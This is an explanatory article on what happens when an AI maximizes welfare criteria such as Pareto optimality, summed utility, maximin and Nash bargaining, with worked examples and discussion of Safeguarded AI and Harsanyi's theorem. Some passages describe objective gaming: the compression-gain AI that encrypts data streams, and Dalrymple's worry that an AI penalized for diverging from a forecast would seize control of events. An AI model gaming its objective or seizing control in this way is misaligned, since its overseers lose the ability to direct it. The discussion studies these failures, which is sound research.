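# What happens when an AI directly maximizes a welfare criterion: Pareto optimality, summed utility, maximin and Nash bargaining

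## Welfare criteria, optimizers and corner solutions

Welfare economics evaluates outcomes by how well off they leave the people they affect. It uses welfare criteria, which are rules that rank or select outcomes by the utilities of everyone affected. A government might use one to compare two tax schedules, or a hospital to compare two ways of allotting kidneys. AI researchers have recently taken up these rules as candidate objectives for AI systems. The basic reason, given by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, is that once an algorithm makes decisions that affect more than one person, somebody has to decide how it should weigh conflicting preferences. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, explain that a welfare criterion looks convenient because it gives every available choice a score,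 and developers already train AI systems to maximize scores. They add that a bad welfare function will do harm however good the intentions behind it.

An AI that directly maximizes a welfare criterion may choose an outcome that nobody who endorsed the criterion had in mind. One person may receive everything, or the criterion may permit no action at all. Whether this happens depends partly on the criterion and partly on which outcomes the AI can reach.

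### Utilities and the feasible set

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent how strongly a person prefers it. The numbers are usually obtained with a method from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) illustrates their theory with a person who can compare a Buick tomorrow, a Cadillac tomorrow, and a coin toss between the two. If someone finds an outcome exactly as good as an even gamble between a better and a worse one, its utility is halfway between theirs. Preferences over gambles fix a person's utility function except for its zero and its unit, so the function still describes the same preferences if every number is multiplied by a positive constant or has the same constant added to it. The method does not fix how one person's unit compares with another's, so a criterion that adds utilities across people, or compares their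 levels, requires additional information.

The feasible set contains all the outcomes that the AI could bring about, each of which can be described by the utilities it gives people. Suppose an AI has 100 units of some divisible good to split between Ann and Ben. Ann gets utility 2 from each unit and Ben gets 1, and we assume these utilities are comparable. If Ann receives x units and Ben gets the rest, their utilities are (2x, 100 − x), with Ann's first. On a graph with Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, these points form a straight line from (0, 100), where Ben has everything, to (200, 0), where Ann does. The AI could also throw units away, so the feasible set includes the triangle under the line as well.

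Nash assumes that the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Lotteries justify this assumption, because an AI that could bring about either of two outcomes could also toss a coin between them, and the expected utilities of the toss lie midway between the two points. Nash also assumes that the set is compact (bounded and containing its boundary), which guarantees that a best point exists.

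### Four criteria

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome is Pareto optimal if no Pareto improvement on it is feasible. In symbols, u = (u₁, …, uₙ) is Pareto optimal if the feasible set contains no v with vᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every person i and vⱼ > uⱼ for at least one person j. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto developed the idea in the first decade of the twentieth century. The Pareto optimal points form the Pareto frontier. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) divides welfare economics into the problems of reaching the frontier (efficiency) and choosing a point on it (equity).

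The Pareto criterion tests only for efficiency. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999), a Nobel lecture, recounts how it came to dominate welfare economics from the 1940s onwards, after Lionel Robbins and others had persuaded economists that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis. The Pareto criterion doesn't need such comparisons, but Sen notes that it "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues". With Ann and Ben, a split fails the criterion only if it leaves some of the 100 units unused. Every split that hands out all 100 is Pareto optimal, including (200, 0) and (0, 100), because any change takes units away from one of them.

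The utilitarian criterion selects the outcome with the largest sum of utilities, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, or the largest weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ. Jeremy Bentham pioneered this approach in 1789. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived the weighted sum from axioms about rational choice under risk. For Ann and Ben, the sum is 2x + (100 − x), or 100 + x. Moving one unit from Ben to Ann raises the sum by one, so the sum is largest when Ann has all 100 units and the utilities are (200, 0).

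Maximin selects the outcome that maximizes min(u₁, …, uₙ), the utility of the worst-off person. Economists took it up after the philosopher John Rawls published a theory of justice in 1971. Rawls himself applied the principle to primary goods (all-purpose means such as income and liberties) rather than utilities (Fleurbaey 2026, *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Ann's utility rises with x and Ben's falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. Setting 2x equal to 100 − x gives Ann 33.3 units and both of them a utility of 66.7. Ben ends up with twice as many units as Ann because he gets less utility from each one.

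John Nash's 1950 criterion starts from a disagreement point d = (d₁, …, dₙ), the utilities people would get if they reached no agreement. Among the feasible outcomes that leave nobody below that point, it selects the one that maximizes the product of gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)…(uₙ − dₙ). Nash treated the case of two people and derived the product from a few conditions on a fair bargain. If Ann's utility is 2x, Ben's is 100 − x, and both would get nothing without an agreement, the product is 2x(100 − x), which peaks at x = 50. The utilities there are (100, 50) and the product is 5,000, compared with 4,444 at the maximin split and zero at x = 0 and x = 100. Ann's factor of 2 does not affect where the peak falls, because doubling all of one person's utilities doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged.

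Changing the disagreement point, the fallback if no agreement is reached, does move the peak. Garrido-Merchán (2026) remarks in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a designer has to specify this fallback and usually leaves it implicit. Suppose Ben could secure a utility of 40 without any agreement. The disagreement point is now (0, 40), the product is 2x(60 − x), and the peak shifts to x = 30, with utilities of (60, 70). Ben's share has grown from 50 units to 70, though the goods and both people's tastes have not changed. Now suppose Ben already has a claim to everything, so that the disagreement point is (0, 100). Ann cannot gain from any split unless Ben loses. Nash excludes such cases by considering only situations in which both people could gain. A program that applied the formula anyway would find only one admissible split, the fallback itself.

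The condition that nobody may fall below the disagreement point is easy to leave out of a program. Without it, an optimizer can give a high score to an outcome that leaves both people worse off, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

### From a short list to a search

A committee might have to choose between three proposals, which give Ann 40, 50 or 60 units. An AI can instead search every split from 0 to 100. The table shows how many units Ann gets under each criterion, with the two utilities in brackets.

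| Criterion | Best of the three proposals | Best of all splits |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | all three | every split |
| Sum of utilities | 60 (120, 40) | 100 (200, 0) |
| Maximin | 40 (80, 60) | 33.3 (66.7, 66.7) |
| Nash product from (0, 0) | 50 (100, 50) | 50 (100, 50) |

On the committee's list, the sum looks like a moderate rule that slightly favours Ann. The formula is the same in both columns. It gives a moderate result on the list because the committee's members never thought of leaving Ben with nothing, so the list didn't include that option.

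*Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the difficulties of AI alignment, describes the general pattern. A programmer considers some options, sees that the highest-scoring one is also good, and concludes that an AI that maximizes the score will do good. But the AI searches a larger space, which contains an option with a still higher score and much less benefit, or none. The article's example is a 2009 talk in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize the gain in compression of its sensory data over time, which he expected to motivate science and art. In the discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, suggested that the AI would score higher by building devices that encrypt regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key.

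Yudkowsky (2016) hypothesizes in *Edge instantiation* that, for most utility functions people might try to write down, the maximum will lie at an edge of the solution space that looks weird and extreme to them. Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. A welfare criterion can leave out a person in this way. Suppose Carla also wants some of the 100 units, but the calculation omits her utility. All four criteria then rule out giving her anything, since Ann or Ben could have used any unit she received. A summed objective neglects distribution in much the same way, because it depends only on the total.

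Forbidding one extreme solution tends not to solve the problem. According to the idea of *edge instantiation*, the best remaining solution will probably lie at another edge. In the split between Ann and Ben, for example, if designers forbid shares above 90 units, the sum is largest when Ann has exactly 90.

These articles argue from thought experiments and concern simple objectives in general. One fair objection is that a welfare criterion is a better target than smiles or compression, because it is computed from people's own utilities. However, one can work out when the maximum lies at an edge for each of the four criteria.

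### Linear and concave objectives

An objective is linear if an extra unit of something adds the same amount wherever one starts. On a compact convex set, a linear objective always has an optimum at an extreme point, a point that does not lie between two other points of the set. For the splits between Ann and Ben, the extreme points are x = 0 and x = 100. In a space with finitely many dimensions, this follows because every point of such a set is a weighted average of extreme points. The objective's value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at those extreme points. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of those extreme points scores at least as high as the point itself.

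Morrison, in *Linear programming*, describes this as the existence result behind George Dantzig's simplex algorithm, which solves linear problems by moving from corner to corner. The lecture notes *Solutions of linear programs* extend it to convex objectives, so the sum would still have its maximum at a corner if each further unit brought Ann or Ben more utility than the one before. The result also applies beyond toy problems, since Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a version of it for AI models that maximize summed utility.

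Most goods, though, bring diminishing returns, so the tenth meal of the day is worth less than the first. Let Ann's utility be 2√x and Ben's √(100 − x). The sum is now strictly concave in x, so its graph bends downwards everywhere and can have its maximum inside the interval. The maximum is where one more unit would add the same amount to either person's utility, so 1/√x = 1/(2√(100 − x)), which gives x = 80. Ann has 80 units and Ben 20, with utilities of about 17.9 and 4.5. The total is 22.4, compared with 20 if Ann has everything and 21.2 if they share equally.

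Strict concavity makes an interior optimum possible but does not guarantee it. The square root does produce one, because the utility added per unit grows without limit as a person's share approaches zero. With a gentler curve, Ann's hundredth unit might still add more utility than Ben's first, and the sum would again be largest if Ann had everything.

The 80/20 split also doesn't reflect any concern for equality in the criterion. Fleurbaey notes that the utilitarian sum has no aversion to unequal utilities, and that any preference it has for more equal incomes comes only from an empirical fact, how much individual utility functions bend. An AI that maximizes a sum will thus split resources more or less evenly depending on its estimates of that bend. Sen also objects that the utilitarian ideal gives a smaller share of income to someone who gets less utility out of it, perhaps because of a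 handicap. Ben is such a person. He gets half the utility that Ann would from any given amount, and he ends up with a quarter as many units. Maximin reverses the split, giving Ann 20 units and Ben 80, with a utility of 8.9 each.

The Nash product from (0, 0) still peaks at 50 units each. Maximizing a product of gains is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms, and the logarithm is strictly concave and falls without limit as a gain approaches zero. The criterion in effect includes diminishing returns, which is why the Nash split lay inside the interval even when Ann and Ben had linear utilities. The result does change when two people's utilities differ in curvature. Garrido-Merchán considers a pie divided between one person whose utility equals their share and another whose utility is the square root of their share. The Nash product gives two thirds to the first person and only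 one third to the person with diminishing returns, although one might have expected the rule to protect the latter.

Plotted in utilities instead of units, the second version of the example has a smooth frontier, a quarter of an ellipse. The sum is still a linear objective and its optimum is still an extreme point, as is every other point on the curve. The theorem gives cause for worry when the extreme points are few and far apart, as they are on the straight line from (0, 100) to (200, 0).

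### Extreme allocations, empty choice sets and indifference

A corner solution is an optimum at an extreme point of the feasible set. A degenerate solution satisfies a criterion but defeats its purpose. Many corner solutions are sensible, including one in an example from Nash, where Bill and Jack barter nine small goods without money. The possible gains form a polygon, and the product of their gains is largest at one of its vertices. There, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

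Degeneracy takes three forms, and the most conspicuous is an extreme allocation such as (200, 0). If the utility figures are right, this allocation is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds, since Ann gains more than Ben loses. But even a small difference between their figures puts the maximum of the sum at the corner. Ann would receive all 100 units whether she gained 2 or 1.01 utility per unit, and at 0.99 Ben would receive them all. With linear utilities, a small measurement error can therefore decide who gets everything.

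The opposite failure is an empty choice set, which leaves the AI nothing to do. This happened with the disagreement point at (0, 100), where no bargain benefits both people. It also happens if an AI may act only when its action is a Pareto improvement. Once Ann and Ben hold all 100 units between them, no redistribution qualifies, so the AI can't change a 99 to 1 division any more than an equal one.

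A criterion is indifferent between very different outcomes when it gives them the same score. Pareto optimality ranks no full split above another. The sum has the same weakness if Ann and Ben both get utility 1 from each unit, because the total is then 100 however the AI divides the good. Korinek and Balwit describe the general case, in which utility is linear in consumption and the utilitarian criterion reduces to total consumption, regardless of who consumes it.

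In Nash's barter example, the largest total gain that Bill and Jack can achieve is 18, and several trades achieve it. In one, Bill gains 14 and Jack gains 4. In another, Bill gains 20 and Jack loses 2. These trades are equally good under the criterion of an AI that maximizes the sum, so its choice depends on how the software breaks ties, which may be by the order of a list or a rounding error.

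## An AI allowed to make only Pareto improvements

Developers could also use the Pareto criterion to limit an AI's options and let another rule choose among them. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes under the name davidad, proposed this in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) and in the discussion below it. The list describes an approach called Safeguarded AI, in which developers would confine a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and extract only plans that carry out limited tasks and verifiably meet safety criteria. Dalrymple also requires, on ethical grounds, that these plans come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens".

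People would submit their own models of the world and their own specifications, and the system would search for a Nash bargaining solution. The disagreement point would be a random dictatorship, in which one person is chosen at random and gets what they want. Dalrymple later explained that this person could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence.

Suppose Ann would have 20 units of the good and Ben 30 without the AI, which can raise the total to 100. A split of the 100 is a Pareto improvement if Ann gets between 20 and 70. If the lottery picks Ann, she takes 70 units and leaves Ben his 30. If it picks Ben, he takes 80 and leaves Ann her 20. With diminishing returns (utilities of 2√x for Ann and √(100 − x) for Ben), the lottery is worth about 41 guaranteed units to Ann and 52 to Ben. Both would therefore prefer a split that gives each of them more than that,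 and they have about 7 units left to bargain over.

The restriction ensures that nobody ends up worse off than they would be without the AI. Without the restriction, the person drawn could choose anything. Ann might take all 100 units, and someone who hated other people might have the AI torment them. That prospect would give hateful people leverage in the negotiation. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Thomas Cederborg accepts that the restriction removes this leverage, but objects that in a large population the AI would have no Pareto improvements to choose from.

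### Gregg and Jeff

The objection relies on people having preferences about one another, which their utility functions reflect. If someone believes that heretics deserve eternal torment, any improvement in a heretic's life lowers the believer's utility. So relieving a heretic's excruciating pain is not a Pareto improvement, even if it affects nobody else in any other way.

Cederborg imagines two such people, Gregg and Jeff, whose definitions of heresy differ so much that everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. If the AI cured Carla of a disease, it would make at least one of them worse off, because she is a heretic to Gregg, to Jeff or to both. The same is true of a benefit to anyone else, including Gregg and Jeff, since each is a heretic to the other. The AI can't satisfy them by punishing people either, because its victims would object, so no Pareto improvement remains.

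The AI can't solve the problem by doing nothing, because Gregg thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. This part of the argument works without Jeff. It requires only one person like Gregg and somebody he condemns who objects to the punishment.

The argument assumes that Gregg and Jeff will not accept any compensation, not even more influence over the far future. Cederborg grants that few people are so rigid, but the argument needs only two among billions. Cederborg doesn't estimate how many there are, but argues that their morality is made up of ordinary beliefs. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment, that anyone who could stop a serious crime and doesn't is a bad person, and that bad people should not run the world. It is harder to say how many would hold to all three if the alternative to the AI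 were, for instance, human extinction.

If the AI considers fewer people's preferences, Pareto improvements may exist but be cruel. In another of Cederborg's examples, the AI considers only Bob's and Dave's preferences. Bob wants the AI to punish heretics, who he thinks make up half of humanity, and will not agree to anything unless they suffer. Dave is an altruist who agrees if the average life is better than it would be without superintelligence. Every Pareto improvement therefore makes some people's lives much better and punishes the rest.

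The punishment can be severe. Suppose the average quality of life would be 10 without the AI, and the AI can raise it to 100 for everyone who is not a heretic. Dave will agree as long as the heretics' lives are above −80. If the average without the AI were −40, he would agree to anything above −180. The heretics could prevent the punishment if they had a veto, but then nothing would satisfy both them and Bob.

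### Twenty cakes

A commenter on Cederborg's post replied that hostile people can still gain from a deal. In the commenter's example, nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake. One button can produce up to 20 more cakes, and another produces torture. A heretic's utility is the number of cakes they receive minus the amount of torture. The fanatic's utility is the number of cakes they receive, plus the amount of torture the heretics suffer, minus the number of cakes the heretics receive.

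Now the AI gives the fanatic 11 cakes and each heretic one, and tortures nobody. Each heretic gains 1. The fanatic gains 11 from eating cake and loses 9 from watching the heretics eat theirs, a net gain of 2, so everyone is better off. The commenter concluded that Pareto improvements exist as long as the gains from an agreement outweigh people's desire to reduce each other's utility. The commenter thought this condition likely to hold in practice, because real-world fanatics and heretics already trade with each other.

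The commenter admits that the division isn't especially fair. The fanatic is one person in ten but can insist on half of the 20 cakes. Greater hostility makes the split more unequal. In the example, the fanatic needs one cake in return for each cake that a heretic receives. If the fanatic needed 19, the heretics could have only one cake between them, and the fanatic would get the other 19.

Even then the AI has something to offer, because the heretics don't mind how much cake the fanatic eats. Gregg and Jeff do mind, and each resents a cake the other gets k times as much as he enjoys one of his own. If Gregg gets g cakes and Jeff gets j, neither is worse off only if g ≥ kj and j ≥ kg. If k is below 1, a deal is possible. If k is greater than 1, both conditions hold only when g and j are zero, however many cakes the AI has to give. The set of Pareto improvements can therefore be empty even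 when both people would accept compensation. This happens whenever each resents the other's cake more than he enjoys his own and the AI can't offer either of them anything the other doesn't resent.

Cederborg's version of Gregg and Jeff is the extreme case, in which k is infinite. Whether the cake example answers the objection therefore depends on whether people will trade off their hostility against other goods, and at what rate. As evidence that hostility is common, the commenter cited a survey in which over 20% of people agreed that they would take a punch to ensure that someone they disliked received two. Taken literally, this answer implies a k of at least one half, which could still leave room for a deal. But when everyone has a veto, the least flexible person in the population decides, and a survey of typical attitudes is weak evidence about that person.

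Cederborg and the commenter also disagreed about whether the fanatics' absolute hostility would last. They were discussing an AI that works from the preferences people would have if they knew more and had reflected at length. The commenter initially put the chance that no Pareto improvements exist at 20%, partly because reflection might change the fanatics' minds. Cederborg replied that reflection would have to change the mind of every fanatic. Cederborg thought a method of reflection designed to do that would rewrite their morality in ways they would find horrific.

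Another possible solution is to ignore hostile preferences. Economists usually do this without saying so. For example, they don't reject a tax reform just because someone wants its beneficiaries to suffer. The commenter suggested that the AI should likewise disregard any objection to another person's happiness. Such meddlesome preferences also play a part in Sen's liberal paradox, a theorem about individual rights.

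Cederborg answered with an example in which nobody is hostile. Intef and Ahmose both want the AI to restore an ancient Egyptian temple from its original stones. Builders used the stones first for a Middle Kingdom temple and later for a New Kingdom one. Intef believes the AI has a duty to rebuild the older temple, while Ahmose believes it has a duty to rebuild the newer one. If each would rather have no AI than one that builds the wrong temple, no action satisfies both. Excluding hostility therefore isn't enough, since any two absolute and incompatible demands can leave the AI with no Pareto improvement to make.

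In the list, Dalrymple asks only for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements, which suggests a less strict rule. An AI could choose the plan that minimizes people's losses. But it would then have to decide whether one large loss is better or worse than a thousand small ones, the kind of comparison the Pareto criterion avoids. Cederborg also expects relaxed versions of the rule to favour fanatics who are barely willing to accept a bribe. The cake example supports this, because the fanatic's share grows with k.

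### A goal and a veto

An AI allowed to make only Pareto improvements may be unable to change anything, because the rule forbids any change that would leave even one person worse off. Pareto optimality is much less restrictive as a goal, where it excludes almost nothing except waste.

These failures are closely related because a baseline with no feasible Pareto improvement is by definition Pareto optimal. Cederborg gives the example of a baseline in which an AI makes everyone feel as if they were on fire for as long as it can. If Gregg and Jeff are rigid enough to want even this to continue, relieving anyone would make Gregg or Jeff worse off. An AI that aims for Pareto optimality could therefore choose this outcome, and an AI restricted to Pareto improvements could not end it.

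A veto can also rule out every option even when nobody is a fanatic. Glick and Lozada observe that every court case has a winner and a loser, so scholars who wanted to judge legal decisions by efficiency could not use the Pareto criterion. An AI that had to settle a dispute over child custody or the route of a road would face the same difficulty.

### Who is worse off, and compared with what?

Whether a change harms someone depends on the baseline. The British economist John Hicks made a related point about economic reforms in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939). From a given starting point, a government can reach some Pareto optimal states without making anyone worse off, but reaching the others would leave some people with less than they had.

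If the starting point is unjust, the restriction protects unjust gains. Suppose Ben has 30 units only because he stole 25 of them from Ann. The AI may give Ann most of the new wealth, but it must leave Ben with at least 30 units. The table shows how the choice of baseline changes the ways the AI may distribute 100 units.

| Baseline | Ann's units | Ben's units | Shares the AI may give Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
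| Present holdings | 20 | 30 | 20 to 70 |
| Holdings before the theft | 45 | 5 | 45 to 95 |
| Forecast of a ruinous war | 0 | 0 | 0 to 100 |
| Forecast of prosperity | 60 | 60 | none |

The last two rows matter because the "world without superintelligence" is a forecast. If the forecast is bleak enough, the AI is allowed to give everything to Ann, because this still counts as an improvement for everyone. With an optimistic forecast, it may not be allowed to distribute any units. Whoever makes the forecast therefore has a large say in what the AI is allowed to do, and people who expect to gain from a bleak or optimistic forecast have a reason to influence it.

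Dalrymple's list uses a similar baseline for another purpose, to discourage an AI from seeking power. Dalrymple proposes penalizing plans that make the world diverge from a forecast of what would happen if no powerful AI acted, but notes that this could backfire, since the AI could reduce the penalty by taking control of events and forcing them to follow the forecast. The proposed remedy is to make the AI deeply uncertain about human behaviour, so that its best way of limiting the divergence is to leave people alone.

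This baseline also differs from the one in the Pareto restriction. One is a world where no superintelligence exists, and the other is a world where it may exist but does nothing. The commenter on Cederborg's post came to agree that, with the first baseline, anyone who strongly objects to the AI's existence can block every plan, since every plan involves the AI. The commenter then proposed the second baseline, in which the AI already exists, so its existence can't count against a plan. Doing nothing would also always be allowed, because it is the baseline.

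Cederborg replied by describing a slightly different fanatic, who believes that an AI that never acts is not an agent and so can't neglect a duty. This person accepts the baseline but objects as soon as the AI does anything other than punish heretics. The commenter found this objection much less convincing. It requires a more specific attitude, though again only one person has to have it. The second baseline also requires a forecast, because if the AI does nothing, its builders or their rivals will probably try something else.

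### Compensating the losers

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1930s. Hicks pointed out that in a market economy almost any policy change alters prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other. No simple reform is therefore a Pareto improvement. For example, Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports, made bread cheaper but reduced landowners' incomes. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the gain to the community exceeded the landlords' losses only if everyone affected was treated as equal in some sense, an assumption Robbins considered unwarranted.

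Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists didn't need to compare people's utilities. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes his argument that it is enough to show that the people who gain from repeal could fully compensate the landlords and still be better off. He considered it a political question whether the people who gain should actually pay. Hicks adopted the same test, now known as the Kaldor-Hicks criterion. A change that passes it is a potential Pareto improvement, because suitable payments would make it an actual one.

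Hicks knew that people could be harmed without the payments, and wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He recommended that economists consider each reform together with a plan for compensation, including any output that would be lost because of the compensation. Vilfredo Pareto had been stricter. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that in an 1894 article he wanted compensation to count only if it actually took place.

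Suppose an AI starts from 20 units for Ann and 30 for Ben, and considers a plan that produces 100 units and gives them all to Ann. The plan passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because Ann could give Ben 30 units and keep 70, but if nobody makes her do so, Ben gets nothing. With only one good, any plan that increases the total passes the test, whoever receives it, so an AI that maximized by this standard would ignore distribution just as one that maximized total consumption would. If the AI must actually compensate anyone who loses, Ben ends up no worse off, but Gregg keeps his veto because no compensation would satisfy him.

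When there is more than one good, a reform and its reversal can both pass the test, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. In a simple example, Ann has two loaves of bread and Ben has one cheese, and a reform would leave Ann with one loaf and Ben with two cheeses. Both like bread and cheese together much better than two helpings of either. After the reform, Ben could give Ann most of a cheese, and both would be better off than before, so the reform passes. If the reform were then reversed, Ann could give Ben most of a loaf, and both would be better off than they were after the reform, so the reversal passes too.

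An AI that acted whenever a change passed the test could therefore carry out the reform, undo it and start again. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that lawyers and philosophers have used such reversals to challenge cost-benefit analysis. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal does not.

Measuring gains and losses in money does not remove the difficulty. One common measure of a person's gain is the most they could pay after a change and still be as well off as before. Feldman describes a 1974 example by Robin Boadway in which society moves from one efficient division of goods to another, and the sum of these amounts is positive. This suggests that society has gained, but the gainers couldn't compensate the losers, because the total quantity of goods is unchanged and the first division was already efficient.

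Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that Scitovsky's test still depended too much on the particular distributions being compared. He proposed comparing everything that redistribution could achieve in each situation. On a graph of two people's utilities, one situation is better only if its whole frontier lies outside the other's. This rules out reversals, but the frontiers may cross, for example if a reform raises Ann's highest achievable utility but lowers Ben's. Samuelson's test then ranks neither situation above the other, and an AI that could make only changes that pass the test would have to leave things as they are.

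## A model that maximizes summed utility

An AI can avoid the vetoes of the Pareto rule by weighing one person's gain against another's loss, usually by adding up utilities. The main argument for adding comes from a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that if a planner and everyone the planner acts for are rational about risk, and the planner respects unanimity, then the planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

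### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Its rationality premise is that each person and the planner rank prospects in line with expected utility theory. Under that theory's independence axiom, if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when both are combined with the same chance of a third. The unanimity premise, Pareto indifference, is that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner.

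Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann and Ben both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann also likes apples, and Ben likes strawberries. On the planner's scale, it is worth 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas. Now compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts.
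- Heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben a strawberry.

In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry. They are therefore indifferent between the tosses, and the planner must be too. Since two coconuts are worth 0, giving Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry must be worth as much as the apple alone plus the strawberry alone.

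Let Ann's utility for an apple be a, meaning that she finds an apple as good as getting a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. If Ben gets a coconut either way, the planner has to agree with her. So if the planner values giving Ann a banana and Ben a coconut at w, giving Ann an apple and Ben a coconut is worth a times w. By the same reasoning, giving Ben a strawberry and Ann a coconut is worth Ben's utility s times a weight v. Giving Ann the apple and Ben the strawberry is worth wa + vs, a weighted sum of their utilities.

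The theorem does not determine the weights, which could even be negative under Harsanyi's original premise. They are positive if the planner also prefers any prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but economists have since proved the theorem in several other ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a planner violates the Pareto principle only slightly, the planner's ranking is still close to a weighted sum. The theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, but people who share an AI may not.

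### Why the sum became the default

The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the proposal that an AI should act on people's preferences after reflection. The post argues that an AI that is rational about risk but maximizes anything other than a weighted sum of people's utilities can make a choice that is bad for everyone.

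Suppose an AI maximizes the expected utility of whoever turns out worst off. It can give Ann and Ben a utility of 4 each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 5. The AI chooses the sure 4, because someone is certain to end up with 0 after the toss. An AI that maximized the sum would toss the coin, since the total utility would be 10 instead of 8.

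A commenter on the post objected that the theorem excludes a kind of fairness. One agent wants to turn most of the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn it into staples, and each would have a 30% chance of winning if they fought over it. An AI that leaves neither agent worse off than fighting would can't choose paperclips or staples for certain. It has to prefer a lottery, such as a coin toss, to both of its possible results. No expected-utility maximizer can do this, because the expected utility of a lottery is an average and so can't exceed the utility of its best result. An AI that maximizes the weighted sum is indifferent between paperclips, staples and the toss if the weights are equal, and otherwise chooses one of the two certain outcomes. People who think the toss is better than either certain outcome therefore have a reason to reject the premise that the planner follows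 expected utility theory.

Sen raised a different objection, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also discuss. The utilities in the theorem represent preferences between gambles and may not measure well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with five units of well-being each have a summed utility of 4.5, while one person with ten and another with none have 3.2. The sum then favours equality, although total well-being is the same in both cases. Whether an AI that adds utilities is utilitarian in the traditional sense therefore depends on how cautious people should be when they gamble with their own well-being.

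Summed utility has become a common choice in machine learning despite both objections. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites the theorem as a reason to train language models on a reward that adds up users' utilities, though it notes that its own utilities are defined over outcomes known for sure, not lotteries. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as a vector of weights on the features of an outcome. It rescales the vectors to a common length, averages them, and proposes the average as the objective for a policy that allocates hearts. Maximizing this average is the same as maximizing the sum of the rescaled utilities.

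### The impact of a model

Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a model that maximizes summed utility. In their framework, a model answers queries by choosing between two options, each with a list of numerical features. A person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features, and people differ in their weights.

Suppose the query is which of two patients should get a kidney. The first would gain 10 more years of life than the second but has waited 2 years less, so the difference between the options is (10, −2). Ann values each year of life gained at 1 and each year of waiting at 3, so choosing the first patient is better for her by 10 − 6 = 4. Ben also values each year of life gained at 1 but values each year of waiting at 6, so the same choice is worse for him by 12 − 10 = 2.

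A model's impact is a vector of how much of each feature it delivers, on average, compared with choosing at random. Let α be the difference in features between the two options of a query, and let p be the probability that the model chooses the first. The impact is the average of (p − ½)α over all the queries the model will face. If the model always chooses the first patient in the kidney query, that query contributes (5, −1). A person's welfare is the sum of the impact's entries, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. The kidney decision is worth 2 to Ann and −1 to Ben, relative to a coin toss.

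The paper's Theorem 1 describes which impacts are possible. If a machine could set the probability p separately for every query, its possible impacts would form a zonotope, a convex polytope that is symmetric about the origin because the machine could always reverse all its answers. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are queries and can't do this. The theorem shows that it can still produce every impact in the interior of the polytope and get arbitrarily close to any impact on the boundary.

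Total welfare is linear in the impact, so by the general result about linear objectives, some vertex of the polytope is optimal. Each query contributes (p − ½) times the summed difference in utility between its two options. This contribution is largest at p = 1 if the first option has the higher summed utility, and at p = 0 if the second does. The model therefore always gives the answer with the higher summed utility instead of mixing the two. When no query is tied, this fixes the answer to every query and leaves a single best impact, which is a vertex.

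Suppose that 60 people prefer answer A to a query and 40 prefer answer B, and that each of them gains 1 unit of utility if the model gives their preferred answer instead of the other. Total welfare relative to a coin toss is then 20(p − ½), where p is the probability of A. A model that gave A 60% of the time would score 2, and one that always gave A would score 10. The optimal model therefore always gives A, and it would do the same if the split were 51 to 49. If each of the 40 cared slightly more than one and a half times as much, it would always give B. (Standard RLHF would in effect give A about 60% of the time, provided annotators label consistently.)

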